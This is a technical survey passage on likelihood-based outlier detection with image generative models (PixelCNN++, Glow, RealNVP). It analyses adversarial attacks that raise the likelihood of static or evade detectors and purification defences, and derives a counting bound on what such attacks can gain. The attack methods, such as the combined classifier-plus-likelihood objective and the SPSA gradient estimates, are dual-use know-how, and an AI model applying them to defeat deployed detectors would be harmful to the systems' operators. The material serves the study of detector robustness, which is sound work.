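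A change in context can raise the likelihood of a later value by moving the mean of its predicted curve closer to that value or by narrowing the curve around it. *Shaken, and Stirred* (Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) separated the two effects for a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The model predicted SVHN house numbers with smaller errors and smaller scales than CIFAR-10 photographs, so it gave them higher likelihood. The most direct effect of this kind occurs within a single pixel, where the predicted mean for green depends linearly on the red value, and the mean for blue depends linearly on both red and green.

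The gradient is unreliable at the ends of the pixel range. Salimans and colleagues assign all the probability below 0.5 to the value 0 and all the probability above 254.5 to the value 255, which suits photographs because 255 is much more frequent than its neighbours. But suppose a network has learned a mean of −5 and a scale of 1 for a background that is almost always black. The value 0 then has a probability of 99.6%, and the value 1 has 0.26%. The derivative at 0 is still positive, because raising x in the formula for 0 increases the probability it gives. A signed step of one level therefore changes the pixel to 1 and lowers the log-likelihood by about 6 nats. At 255 the derivative is negative, with the same effect. An attacker can avoid this by computing the likelihood of the whole-number alternatives for such pixels directly.

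### PixelDefend

Song and colleagues wanted to raise likelihoods in order to protect image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, computed to make a classifier give the wrong label. They found that a PixelCNN trained on CIFAR-10 gives adversarial examples lower likelihoods than clean photographs, even when the change is barely visible. Their defence, PixelDefend, "purifies" each incoming image before the classifier sees it. It looks for the image x* that solves

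maximize p(x*) subject to |x*ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

This is the same problem that Pope and colleagues posed for static under Glow, except that Song and colleagues start from a photograph and use a budget of 16 on CIFAR-10, twice that of Pope and colleagues.

Song and colleagues first tried L-BFGS-B, a standard gradient method for problems where each variable has its own limits. They took the first ten CIFAR-10 test images, altered each with a one-step attack on the classifier, and ran the search 100 times per image from random points within the budget. Most runs failed to find an image with a higher likelihood than the altered one, and some ended with lower likelihoods. They attribute this to the "rugged gradient landscape" of PixelCNN.

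The softmax offers a simpler explanation. The model used the PixelCNN++ code with the logistic mixture output changed back to a softmax, so the gradient left out the effect of each pixel value on its own probability. L-BFGS-B checks each step by comparing the change in score with the change the gradient predicted, and it can stop early when the two disagree. The random starting points would make this worse. In a separate test, random changes of up to 8 levels raised the number of test images above 4.5 bits per dimension from 175 to 9,874 out of 10,000. A search that starts from such an image and stops early will end with a worse score than the original image.

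PixelDefend therefore uses a greedy pass without gradients:

1. Go through the pixel values in the model's own order: row by row, then column by column, then colour by colour.
2. For each value, compute the 256 probabilities, given the values already changed.
3. Among the whole numbers within ε of the original value, choose the likeliest, and move on.

The gradient through a softmax includes only a pixel value's effect on the predictions of later values. The greedy pass ignores that effect and picks each value by its own probability, so it may not find the most likely image. For the two-pixel image (120, 100) and a budget of 8, it chooses (128, 108), which raises the log-likelihood by 2.64 nats. The best choice, (126, 108), raises it by 2.89 nats because a slightly less likely first value makes the second easier to predict. The greedy pass is also sequential, but caching repeated computations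 let Song and colleagues purify 3.6 CIFAR-10 images per second on one graphics card.

The greedy pass raised the likelihood of the altered images, though not to the level of clean photographs. With an attacker budget of 8, it increased the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ResNet classifier from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack tested.

Purification also weakened Song and colleagues' own detector, which ranks an image's likelihood among those of the training images and so acts as a one-sided threshold. After purification, the detector caught far fewer adversarial examples, and for two of the attack methods it could barely tell them from normal images. This is welcome for a defender, because purification is supposed to bring images back to the training distribution. But an attacker who ran the greedy pass before submitting the image would have weakened the detector in the same way. Song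 and colleagues remark in their conclusion that PixelCNN is sensitive in only one direction, since changes that lower the likelihood are easier to detect than changes that raise it.

Choi and colleagues warn that if the input is already an outlier, raising its likelihood has "the exact opposite of the desired effect", because the image remains an outlier but appears more normal under the model. They incorrectly describe PixelDefend as gradient ascent, but the warning applies equally to its greedy pass. They also note that Song and colleagues tested only small changes to normal images.

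The problem is worse in the adaptive version of PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues introduced to avoid damaging clean photographs. This version skips images that already score better than a cutoff (3.2 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10) and purifies the rest with the full budget. Given a mixture of photographs and static, it would leave many of the photographs unchanged and raise the likelihood of all the static.

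### Photographs that evade a likelihood detector

Uesato and colleagues reimplemented PixelDefend, replacing the softmax with the logistic mixture of PixelCNN++, and report that gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood then worked. They give this result in one sentence and a footnote, without before-and-after scores. They may also have used a different optimizer from Song and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer. *Solving Inverse Computational Imaging Problems using Deep Pixel-level Prior* (2018) provides independent support. It describes reconstructing images from camera measurements by backpropagating gradients through PixelCNN++ to the input pixels. The reconstructions improved on earlier methods for three imaging problems, which would be hard to explain if the gradients were useless.

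Their main experiment on likelihoods tests the detector. They used a pretrained PixelCNN that averages 3.02 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images. A threshold of 4.68 rejects 1% of those images. They then made adversarial examples against a classifier, using projected gradient descent with a budget of 8, without taking the detector into account. The threshold rejected 99.7% of these adversarial examples.

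For an attacker who knows about the detector, they changed the quantity to be minimized to

J(x) + λ · (−log p(x))

where J(x) is the classifier's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. J is negative when the classifier is wrong, and λ sets how much weight the likelihood gets. With the same threshold, the detector caught 0% of the resulting adversarial examples. They even had higher likelihoods than the photographs from which they were made.

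An attacker can raise an image's likelihood under the PixelCNN and fool the classifier at the same time, with somewhat slower progress on each. This works because two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions interfere very little with each other. Song and colleagues had predicted that it would be difficult. They argued that because the two models are trained separately, a change that raises the likelihood has little to do with a change that fools the classifier, so few images should do both.

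Song and colleagues' two other reasons for thinking PixelDefend secure concerned gradients, and they failed as well. Song and colleagues had tried to backpropagate through the whole purification procedure, but the gradients vanished. Uesato and colleagues avoided backpropagation by using SPSA, which makes a small random change to all pixels, then the opposite change to the original image, and compares the scores of the two results. It averages thousands of such comparisons to estimate the gradient. This attack reduced the protected classifier's accuracy to 10%, measured on only 100 images because the attack takes a lot of computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reports 9% with the same perturbation budget and a different way of approximating the gradient. SPSA needs only scores, so it could also raise the likelihood under a softmax model if the random changes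 are at least one whole pixel level.

The detector experiment is good evidence that gradient search can raise an autoregressive likelihood within a small budget, even when it is also optimizing for a second goal. It is weak evidence about outliers, because the images began as CIFAR-10 photographs, 99% of which pass the threshold. The average photograph's log-likelihood could drop by 1.66 bits per dimension, about 5,100 bits in total, and the photograph would still be accepted. The attacker mainly had to avoid lowering the likelihood as much as an ordinary attack on the classifier does.

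Uniform static starts above the threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension. No model that assigns probabilities to whole-number images can average below 8 bits per dimension on it, because no code can compress uniformly random data on average. To reach the threshold, an attacker has to remove an average of at least 3.32 bits per dimension, or about 10,200 bits per image. The gap is probably larger, since a model trained on photographs will do worse on static than the uniform distribution does.

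### Starting from static

Dalal, Li and Taori (2019), in *Autoregressive Models*, tested which outliers a PixelCNN++ detector rejects without an attack. They trained the model on CIFAR-10 and set the threshold two standard deviations above the average bits per dimension of the training images.

| Images | Accepted by the one-sided threshold |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, test images | 94.7% |
| SVHN, test images | 100% |
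| Completely black or white | 100% |
| Random noise | 0% |
| Samples from a generative adversarial network | 0% |

As with Glow, house numbers pass the detector without an attack. So do black images, which score 0.008 bits per dimension, and white ones, which score 0.16. Other plain colours might not, because Umapathi and colleagues found that the log-likelihood of single-colour images varies with the colour, from nearly 0 to about −20,000. The samples in the last row average 6.52 bits per dimension, which is odd because Dalal and colleagues consider them visually indistinguishable from real images. Static and these samples are the useful starting points for a likelihood-raising attack on this detector.

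The same paper comes closest to such an attack. Dalal and colleagues applied gradient steps directly to the pixels of nine images under a PixelCNN++ trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They used three test digits, three images of random noise, and a black, a grey and a white image, and let the pixels change by any amount. The noise and the grey image turned into patterns of lines that resemble parts of digits but never form a whole digit. The real digits' scores worsened from 0.6 to 7 bits per dimension after a few steps, though the digits looked the same. The paper doesn't give scores for the noise images, so it is unknown whether any would have passed a threshold.

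In a related experiment that does report scores, Dalal and colleagues trained a network to turn coloured digits into images that PixelCNN++ finds likely, while a second network had to recover the original from the result. The score of the translated images improved from about 8 to 3 bits per dimension, but they also became lines instead of digits. Real test digits average 0.8 under the same model, so the translated images were still much less likely than real ones.

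Dalal and colleagues attribute the difficulty to vanishing gradients. If real images lie on a thin surface within the space of all images, a good model puts nearly all its probability on that surface, and where the probability is zero, its gradient is zero too. But the search uses the logarithm of the probability. In the tails of a logistic curve with scale s, the log-density has slope 1/s, which gets steeper as the curve narrows. The computed gradient in their two-dimensional illustration is zero nearly everywhere, but this may be due to rounding, because far above the mean, the two areas whose difference gives the probability both round to 1. Salimans and colleagues provide code meant to compute the logarithm in a numerically stable way.

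The black background may explain why some digits got worse. Most pixels in an MNIST image are exactly 0, where the derivative of the own term points away from the value the model considers nearly certain. Steps that are too long would also make digits worse. Both problems would be less serious for static, in which few pixels are exactly 0 or 255, so the failure on digits is weak evidence about how an attack on static would go.

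Other researchers have used gradients to turn noise into pictures. Jayaram and Thickstun start from white noise and climb the log-likelihood of an autoregressive model in order to generate samples faster. They make the discrete probabilities differentiable by placing a Gaussian of width τ on each possible pixel value k:

p(y | context) = Σ over k of P(k | context) · N(y; k, τ²)

Here y is the noisy pixel value and N is the Gaussian density. They lower τ in stages and add fresh noise at every step, so that the search reaches a typical sample instead of the densest point. They also fine-tune the network for each τ on images with that amount of noise. They applied the method to PixelCNN++ to fill in missing parts of images and increase their resolution. *Improved Autoregressive Modeling with Distribution Smoothing* (2021) likewise trains a PixelCNN++ on noisy images and uses its gradient to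 clean up samples. The samples look more realistic than those of the ordinary model, although the likelihoods are worse. Zhai and colleagues later used the same approach with TarFlow.

As with TarFlow, these gradients come from models trained on noisy images. Gradients from a detector trained only on clean photographs may more typically produce lines like those on MNIST. An attacker could fine-tune a copy of the detector, but the original detector would still have to score the final image.

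As of October 2026, there appears to be no published attack that perturbs static or images from another dataset, within a fixed budget, to raise their likelihood under PixelCNN++ or a later autoregressive image model. The experiment would take little compute. PixelCNN++ scores images with whole-number pixel values and adds no dequantization noise, so if the attacker changes pixel values in steps of one level, the final score is exactly the one the detector will compute.

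## Why small changes move the likelihood so much

Under Glow, changing each pixel value of a static image by a few levels closed about nine tenths of the gap to an average photograph. Part of the explanation is that any density fitted to strongly correlated data, even without a neural network, is very steep in some directions. For a Gaussian, one can calculate the best attack exactly. The rest concerns what flows learn and how they behave far from their training images. Some steps in that part are proved or measured, and others are still guesses.

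### The best attack on a Gaussian

Take a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance matrix K. The eigenvectors of K are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently. Let λᵢ be the variance along direction i, and dᵢ the input's deviation from the mean along it. Then

log p(x) = constant − ½ Σ dᵢ²/λᵢ

The subtracted term penalizes distance from the mean. For a deviation of 1, it subtracts 0.5 nats from the log-likelihood when the variance is 1, and 50 nats when the variance is 0.01.

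Suppose an attacker may add any change δ whose Euclidean length is at most ε. If the mean is within reach, the attacker moves there. Otherwise the best change uses the whole budget, and the method of Lagrange multipliers gives, for some positive number γ,

(dᵢ + δᵢ)/λᵢ + γδᵢ = 0, and therefore δᵢ = −dᵢ / (1 + γλᵢ)

The value of γ is the one that gives δ length ε. The attack removes the fraction 1/(1 + γλᵢ) of each deviation. This fraction is close to 1 where the variance λᵢ is small and close to 0 where it is large. Because the penalty is convex, no other change of length ε or less lowers it further.

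In two dimensions, with variances 1 and 0.01, an input that deviates from the mean by (1, 1) has a penalty of ½ (1 + 100) = 50.5 nats.

| Change to the input | Length of the change | Penalty afterwards, nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.5 |
| Remove the first deviation completely | 1 | 50.0 |
| Move straight toward the mean | 0.5 | 21.1 |
| Halve the second deviation | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Halving the second deviation raises the log-likelihood by 37.5 nats, while removing the first raises it by 0.5 nats and takes a perturbation twice as long. The optimal perturbation of length 0.5 also changes the first coordinate by 0.01, which adds only 0.005 nats.

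Pope and colleagues solve the opposite problem, the change that lowers a Gaussian likelihood the most. In the same coordinates, their theorem says

δᵢ = dᵢ / (2ηλᵢ − 1), with 2ηλᵢ ≥ 1 for every i

This is the formula for the raising attack with −2η in place of γ. The deviations now grow, and again mostly where the variance is small. To find η, one solves

Σ cᵢ² / (1 − 2ηλᵢ)² = ε²

The theorem and its proof define c differently. In the theorem, c is UᵀK, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors. This is a matrix, so it doesn't supply one number per direction, and it doesn't depend on the input. In the proof, c is Uᵀ(μ − x), the input's deviations with their signs reversed. Only the proof's definition makes the length of δ equal to ε, so it is the correct one. The equation also has no solution when the input is exactly at the mean, since every cᵢ is then zero. In that case, which Pope and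 colleagues treat separately, the best attack moves the input by ε along the direction of lowest variance.

From the deviation (1, 1), a lowering attack with a budget of 0.5 increases the penalty by 62.5 nats, to 113, while the raising attack reduces it by 37.5. The ratio between the two changes is much larger for an ordinary sample. An input with deviation (1, 0.1) is one standard deviation from the mean in each direction and has a penalty of 1 nat. A raising attack can reduce this penalty by at most 1 nat, but a lowering attack with a budget of 0.5 increases it by 17.5. Large gains in likelihood are therefore possible only for inputs that start as outliers in directions of low variance.

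Pope and colleagues also derive the single fixed change that most lowers the average likelihood of the Gaussian's samples, which is again a step along the lowest-variance direction. No fixed change can raise the average log-likelihood, because adding the same δ to every sample changes it by −½ δᵀK⁻¹δ, which is never positive. The same is true of random static whose average equals the model's mean, so an attacker who wants to raise the likelihood of static images has to compute a new change for each one.

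### Differences between neighbouring pixels

In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the difference between them varies much less than their average. Suppose two neighbours each have mean 120 and standard deviation 60, with a correlation of 0.95. The variance is 60² × 1.95 = 7,020 along the direction in which both rise or fall together, but only 60² × 0.05 = 180 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls.

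The pairs (180, 180) and (180, 60) are equally far from the mean of 120. The first has a log-likelihood 0.5 nats below that of a pair at the mean, and the second is 20 nats below. If an attacker with a budget of 8 moves each value 8 levels toward 120, the first pair gains 0.13 nats and the second gains 5.0, or 39 times as much. Static consists largely of pairs like the second, so its likelihood under such a model is very sensitive to small changes.

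This example limits each pixel value, as the image experiments do, so the formula for a limit on Euclidean distance doesn't apply exactly. For a Gaussian, projected gradient descent still finds the best change under either limit because the penalty is convex.

The same example suggests that a Gaussian can't account for the whole effect. After the attack, (172, 68) still has a penalty of 15 nats, while photographs average only 0.5 nats in that direction. The attack has closed about a quarter of the gap. The fraction could be different for a Gaussian over a complete image, which has many more directions, some with even lower variance. But under Glow the attack closes nine tenths of the gap, so a flow probably offers the attacker opportunities that a Gaussian doesn't.

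### What coupling layers predict

A coupling layer in RealNVP hides part of its input and transforms the hidden values using the visible ones. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* writes the new value as

(x + t) · exp(s)

where a network computes the shift t and the log-scale s from the visible values. If this were the last layer, the hidden value would contribute the following to the log-likelihood, apart from a constant:

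−½ (x + t)² exp(2s) + s

Training favors a large s, but a large s also magnifies x + t. A large s therefore helps only if −t is close to x, so the network learns to predict the hidden pixels. Any image whose hidden pixels are easy to predict then gets a high likelihood, whether or not it resembles the training images.

The usual mask hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so each hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Visualizations show that a small RealNVP with two coupling layers, trained on FashionMNIST, predicts the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well although it was never trained on digits. The scales are largest in areas of a single colour, such as plain backgrounds. The first layers of a RealNVP trained on ImageNet also predict pixels in celebrity faces from neighbouring pixels.

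Flows can also use information that an earlier layer has stored in the image. The paper demonstrates this by replacing the checkerboard with masks that hide the top or bottom half. In a flow trained on clothing, the first layer predicts the bottom half of a digit poorly. The second layer reconstructs the top half almost perfectly, which would be impossible from an unmodified bottom half. The paper's explanation is that the first layer stores information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer uses it.

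These pictures show how a few small flows behave, but they don't prove that this behaviour causes the high likelihoods of outliers. Better evidence comes from two changes to the architecture that make the predictions harder. One is a mask that forces information through several layers before it can return to the part of the image it came from. The other is a narrow layer inside the prediction network that stops the network from copying its input. With either change, a flow trained on FashionMNIST gives clothing a higher average likelihood than digits, reversing the usual order. Both also help a flow trained on celebrity faces, but house numbers still get slightly higher likelihoods than faces.

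None of these experiments includes an attack, but the formula for a single layer suggests two ways small changes could raise the likelihood of static. Suppose exp(s) = 1/2, the best setting if prediction errors are typically 2 levels, and a hidden pixel is 20 levels from its prediction.

| Change | Contribution to the log-likelihood, nats |
|---|---|
| None | −50.7 |
| Move the hidden pixel 8 levels toward its prediction | −18.7 |
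| Leave it alone, but change the visible pixels so that exp(s) = 1/20 | −3.5 |

Moving the pixel raises the log-likelihood by 32 nats. A logistic curve with the same standard deviation, like those in PixelCNN++, would limit that gain to about 7 nats. Changing the visible pixels gains even more because the network stops treating the hidden pixel as predictable, not because that pixel becomes easier to predict.

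The second change requires the network's output s to respond strongly when the visible pixels change by a few levels. That is plausible for static, since the network was never trained on it. It would also explain how attacked static can stay rough and still get a high likelihood. But nobody appears to have recorded the shifts and scales inside Glow during an attack, so this account is a conjecture.

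### What likelihood training leaves open

Training depends only on the likelihood of the training images, which doesn't determine the likelihood of outliers. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* proves that for any bounded density p, finite training set, finite set of outliers and number c, there is another density that equals p at every training image and is at least c at every outlier. The proof surrounds the training images with balls so small that they contain less than half of the probability, then moves all the probability outside them into a tiny region around the outliers.

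The density in the proof is an extreme case. Between the tiny balls it is zero, so it would fail on almost any test image. A milder construction makes the point more convincingly. Let p be a good model of photographs and q a good model of house numbers, and mix them:

p′(x) = 0.99 p(x) + 0.01 q(x)

A photograph, whether from the training set or the test set, loses at most 0.0145 bits of log-likelihood in total across its 3,072 values. Published scores have only two or three decimals, so they don't show this loss. But images of house numbers now score within 6.7 bits per image, or about 0.002 bits per dimension, of what the specialized model q would give them. A designer therefore can't tell from the average likelihood on photographs whether house numbers will score high or low.

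RealNVP can separate the datasets when it is trained to. The same paper trained it to raise the likelihood of one dataset while pushing the likelihood of another below a cutoff. Raising the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lowering that of celebrity faces separated the two clearly. But house numbers, which were in neither set, still scored about as well as CIFAR-10. When training lowered the likelihood of house numbers instead, the faces kept their high likelihood. A flow can learn to reject the outliers it sees in training without learning to reject others.

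Nobody knows the true density of photographs, so one can't say how much of an outlier's high likelihood is the model's error. In *A Step Towards Understanding Normalizing Flows and their Likelihood Behavior*, De Bruin (2024) trained a plain coupling flow on samples from Gaussians, whose density is known, and compared the flow's likelihoods with that density on nearly 300 test distributions. The flow again gave outliers likelihoods that were far too high. The more a test distribution differed from the training data, the more the flow tended to give it likelihoods like those of the training data. This is a master's thesis on synthetic data, but it suggests that the error can occur without images or the extra components of Glow.

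### The base density and the log-determinant

When a flow is linear, as it is for a Gaussian, the log-determinant is the same for every input, so an attack can change the likelihood only through the base density. The flow turns the data into a standard Gaussian by dividing the deviation from the mean in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, so it stretches low-variance directions the most. In the two-dimensional example, it stretches the second direction by a factor of 10.

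Training produces this stretching through the log-determinant. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that the term rewards a flow for being sensitive to small changes in its input, whereas common penalties in machine learning reward the opposite. They conclude that flows trained without a limit on this term are unlikely to learn robust representations. For a single coordinate with variance λ and a scale factor a, the average log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

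−½ a²λ + log a

When a flow with a standard normal base scales a direction of variance λ by a factor a, the average log-likelihood of the training data is highest at a = 1/√λ. A larger a increases the log-determinant but lowers the base density term, and the two balance at the factor that fits the data. A flow that is steep in low-variance directions may therefore be describing the training distribution correctly. The attack can make static slightly more like a photograph in the respect that the model measures, while a person still sees static.

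An ordinary Glow gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images because of the log-determinant. Nalisnick and colleagues also found a higher likelihood for house numbers with a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers only shift values. In that model, the log-determinant comes entirely from the layers that mix the colour channels. Their weights don't depend on the image, so the log-determinant is the same for every image. A flow can therefore make this error even when only the base density term varies between images.

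For this flow, their second-order expansion around the shared mean comes to

SVHN average − CIFAR-10 average ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the base density, and α₁, α₂ and α₃ depend on how the mixing layers scale the three colour channels. The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are how much CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each channel, summed over all positions. Since every α is squared, the difference can't be negative. Replacing the Gaussian base density with a Laplace or logistic one wouldn't change the sign.

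The result relies on several simplifications:

- The two datasets have the same mean image. In fact, the means differ by up to 38 levels at some positions.
- Different pixel values are uncorrelated.
- The shift networks don't contribute to the derivatives of the flow. In a stack of coupling layers they do, because a pixel can change a second pixel in one layer and be changed by it in the next.

The lack of correlation matters most for attacks. If pixels are uncorrelated, the difference between two neighbours varies as much as their sum, and the steep directions in the two-pixel example disappear. The analysis explains the effect of lower contrast, but not why a carefully chosen change of a few levels is so effective.

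It is also unknown how much each term contributes to the gain on static, because Pope and colleagues report only total scores. Nalisnick and colleagues note that the affine layers in the public Glow code use a scale factor between 0 and 1 instead of an exponential. These layers can shrink volume but never expand it, so they contribute at most zero to the log-determinant. An attack can reduce how much they shrink static, but it can't gain anything further from them. Logging both terms at each attack step and repeating the attack on a constant-volume flow would show whether the log-determinant matters.

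### What invertibility rules out

Many outlier detectors use an encoder, a network that compresses an image into a much shorter latent vector, and compute their score from that vector. *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* attacks such detectors by choosing a normal image and changing an outlier until its latent vector is nearly the same:

minimize ‖f(outlier + δ) − f(normal image)‖²

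If the two vectors are equal, any score computed from them is equal too, so the attacker doesn't need to know how the detector computes it.

The paper tested this on ResNet-18, a classifier trained on ImageNet that reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 features. The attack altered a chest X-ray, a lung scan or random noise to match the features of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, with an average error mostly below 0.1% of the largest feature value. A standard detector based on the classifier's confidence did no better than chance on the images made from noise.

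Different images must share latent vectors because there are far more possible images than vectors. An 8-bit image of that size has 1,204,224 bits, while a vector of 512 32-bit numbers has 16,384. The count alone doesn't guarantee that an outlier near a given starting image shares its vector with a given photograph, and the evidence for that comes from the experiment.

A flow f is invertible, so f(x) = f(x′) implies x = x′. An attacker who matched a photograph's latent vector exactly would therefore end up with the photograph itself, which is not an outlier. This argument applies only to exact matches. Two quite different images can have nearly equal latent vectors if the inverse magnifies small differences enough.

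Invertibility offers even less protection to a detector that uses only the likelihood, because such a detector reduces all 3,072 latent values to one number. The standard Gaussian has the same density at every point on a sphere around the origin, so an outlier can have the same likelihood as a photograph even when their latent vectors lie on opposite sides of the sphere. An outlier can also make up for a lower base density with a higher log-determinant.

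For Glow, the paper therefore drops latent matching and instead changes the outlier until its negative log-likelihood matches that of a normal image. On a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the attack started from a picture of a coloured spiral and matched the scores of 160 faces. The altered pictures had almost the same distribution of scores as the faces, and they still looked like spirals. The total change to each picture was limited to a Euclidean length of 10. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this allows an average change of about 23 levels per value, considerably more than a budget of 8.

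The paper suggests this happens because the latent space is full of "holes" where no training image lies, and the attack can easily place an outlier in a hole close to a normal image's latent vector. It doesn't report distances between latent vectors, so this remains a conjecture. The outlier also doesn't need to be close to a normal image in latent space, since two images can have equal likelihoods while being far apart there.

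Some designers give up invertibility to detect outliers better. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* also trains a RealNVP on features from an ImageNet classifier instead of pixels. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a random image of a house number rises from 6% to 73%. But the classifier reduces each image to 1,792 features, so the detector as a whole is not invertible, even though the flow still is. Matching a photograph's features therefore becomes a possible attack again, though the paper doesn't test it.

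### When the inverse fails numerically

Rounding errors can make a mathematically invertible flow non-invertible on a computer. If each layer multiplies a value by 0.1, its inverse multiplies both the value and any rounding error by 10. After seven layers, an error of one part in ten million grows to about the size of the value itself. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) call this an exploding inverse in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*.

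The risk provably depends on the type of coupling layer. If a layer only shifts values and its network has bounded slopes, a single limit on how much the layer or its inverse can magnify a difference holds for all inputs. An affine layer has no such limit, because it multiplies one part of the input by a factor that depends on the other part, so its sensitivity to the second part grows with the size of the first. Its magnification is still limited within any bounded region, but that limit can be enormous.

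Training stabilizes the flow around the training images. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the factors by which the flow stretches different directions. Since the logarithm is steepest near zero, training avoids very small factors, and the base density discourages very large ones. Training evaluates the log-determinant and the base density only at the training images, so neither effect extends to images of static.

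Behrmann and colleagues tested this on a Glow model pretrained on CIFAR-10. They encoded 10,000 images from each outlier dataset, decoded the latent vectors and compared the results with the originals. They compared Glow with a Residual Flow, whose layers are designed to limit how much they magnify differences.

| Images | Glow, share with infinite error | Glow, average error for the rest | Residual Flow, average error |
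|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| SVHN | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | none left | 0.017 |

Glow failed to reconstruct every noise image, including images of two other kinds of noise, while Residual Flow never produced an infinite reconstruction error. But Glow reconstructed images of house numbers as accurately as CIFAR-10 images, so numerical failure can't explain why house numbers have a high likelihood.

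Behrmann and colleagues conclude that likelihoods are not meaningful where the inverse fails, because the change-of-variables formula no longer applies. That goes somewhat beyond what they measured. A failed reconstruction shows that the inverse is unstable, but a likelihood detector runs the flow only from image to latent vector, and that calculation can still be accurate. Even if the likelihood is wrong, a detector that compares it with a threshold will use it to classify the image.

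The experiment shows that an attack to raise the likelihood of static can start in a region where training has left Glow badly behaved. Nobody seems to have checked whether the image is still in such a region when the attack ends. Decoding the latent vector of an attacked image that scores 4.2 would show whether Glow can be inverted at that image.

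## How much a bounded perturbation can gain

Under Glow, an attack with a budget of 8 brought an image of static to 4.2 bits per dimension, 0.8 worse than the average test photograph. Most of the gap was impossible to close with that budget, because almost no static can get below 3.91 bits per dimension under any model, however good the attack. The probabilities of all images add up to one, so a model can give a high likelihood to only a limited number of images, and almost all static is too far from every one of them. You can't tell from a model's test likelihood whether an attack can bring static close to the 3.91 limit.

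### The counting limit

A uniformly random image with D = 3,072 pixel values takes 8 bits per value to record, and practically no such image can be compressed. Suppose an attacker changes each value by at most 8 levels and the model assigns the result b bits per dimension. The original image can then be recorded in two parts. A code based on the model stores the attacked image in b bits per value, and the change to each value, one of the 17 whole numbers from −8 to 8, takes log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits. If b were below 3.91, the two parts together would compress the original image to less than 8 bits per value.

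The same limit follows from counting images:

1. An image that scores b bits per dimension or better has a probability of at least 2^(−bD). Since probabilities add up to one, there are at most 2^(bD) such images.
2. Each of them is within a budget of ε of at most (2ε + 1)^D whole-number images.
3. So at most 2^(bD) × (2ε + 1)^D of the 256^D possible start images have an image scoring b or better within reach.

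Dividing by 256^D gives

share of start images ≤ 2^(−D × (8 − log₂(2ε + 1) − b))

The share is less than one in a billion for a score 0.01 bits per dimension below 8 − log₂(2ε + 1), and less than 2⁻³⁰⁷ for a score 0.1 bits per dimension below it.

| Budget | Possible changes to each value | Best score within reach of static, bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.42 |
| 4 | 9 | 4.83 |
| 8 | 17 | 3.91 |
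| 16 | 33 | 2.96 |
| 32 | 65 | 1.98 |

The formula doesn't include the starting score, so the limit is the same for a model that gives static 15.8 bits per dimension and one that gives it 11.

An attack needs a budget of at least 12 to match the test average of 3.4, so no attack with a budget of 8 could have done so. The attack by Pope and colleagues still gained 6.8 bits per dimension, about 95% of the maximum possible under any model from the same starting score.

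The limit also gives the smallest budget at which an attack could defeat a particular detector. The PixelCNN detector that Uesato and colleagues attacked rejects images above 4.68 bits per dimension. No attack with a budget of 4 can get uniform static past it, because the limit is 4.83. A budget of 5 lowers the limit to 4.54, so an attack could succeed in principle.

### Earlier versions of the argument

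As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this limit for likelihood-raising attacks, but its steps are standard in coding theory. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains the first step, which is that at most four outcomes can have a probability of 1/4 or more, at most eight can have 1/8 or more, and so on. It also points out that one can always design a code that gives a particular random string a short encoding after seeing it. Similarly, the limit applies only to static drawn independently of the model, because a model trained on one particular static image could give that image any likelihood.

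The complete argument closely resembles a result about lossy compression, which replaces each input with a similar one that takes fewer bits to store. A likelihood-raising attack does the same to static. Under the Kraft inequality, the sum of 2^(−length) over all inputs is at most one for a lossless code. *Generalized Forms of the Kraft Inequality for Finite-State Encoders* (2026) extends this to lossy codes by multiplying the bound by the largest number of inputs within the allowed distance of a single output. For images with a budget of 8, that number is 17^D. *Refinements and Generalizations of the Shannon Lower Bound* (2025) uses related extensions to study the Shannon lower bound, an older bound on the average length of a lossy code. For uniform static and errors of up to 8 levels, the Shannon lower bound also gives 3.91 bits.

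A version of this bound holds without a model. In *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi measure a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. They show that moving to another string within a given distance can reduce this length by at most the logarithm of the number of strings within that distance, apart from small terms.

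### Fractional pixels and continuous densities

The limit applies directly to PixelCNN++ because the model assigns true probabilities to images with integer pixel values. Glow assigns a density, which has no upper bound, so the limit does not hold if a detector scores images without adding noise.

For example, a density could consist of spikes, each 1/1,024 of a level wide, at the images whose pixels take only 16 evenly spaced values. Those images would score −log₂(1,024/16) = −6 bits per dimension, and every image is within about 8 levels per pixel of one of them.

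Adding dequantization noise restores the limit. The inequality from Theis and colleagues bounds an image's log-density, averaged over the noise, by log Q(x), where Q(x) is the total probability the model assigns to the image's noisy versions. Q(x) sums to at most one over all images with integer pixel values, so the counting argument applies to Q.

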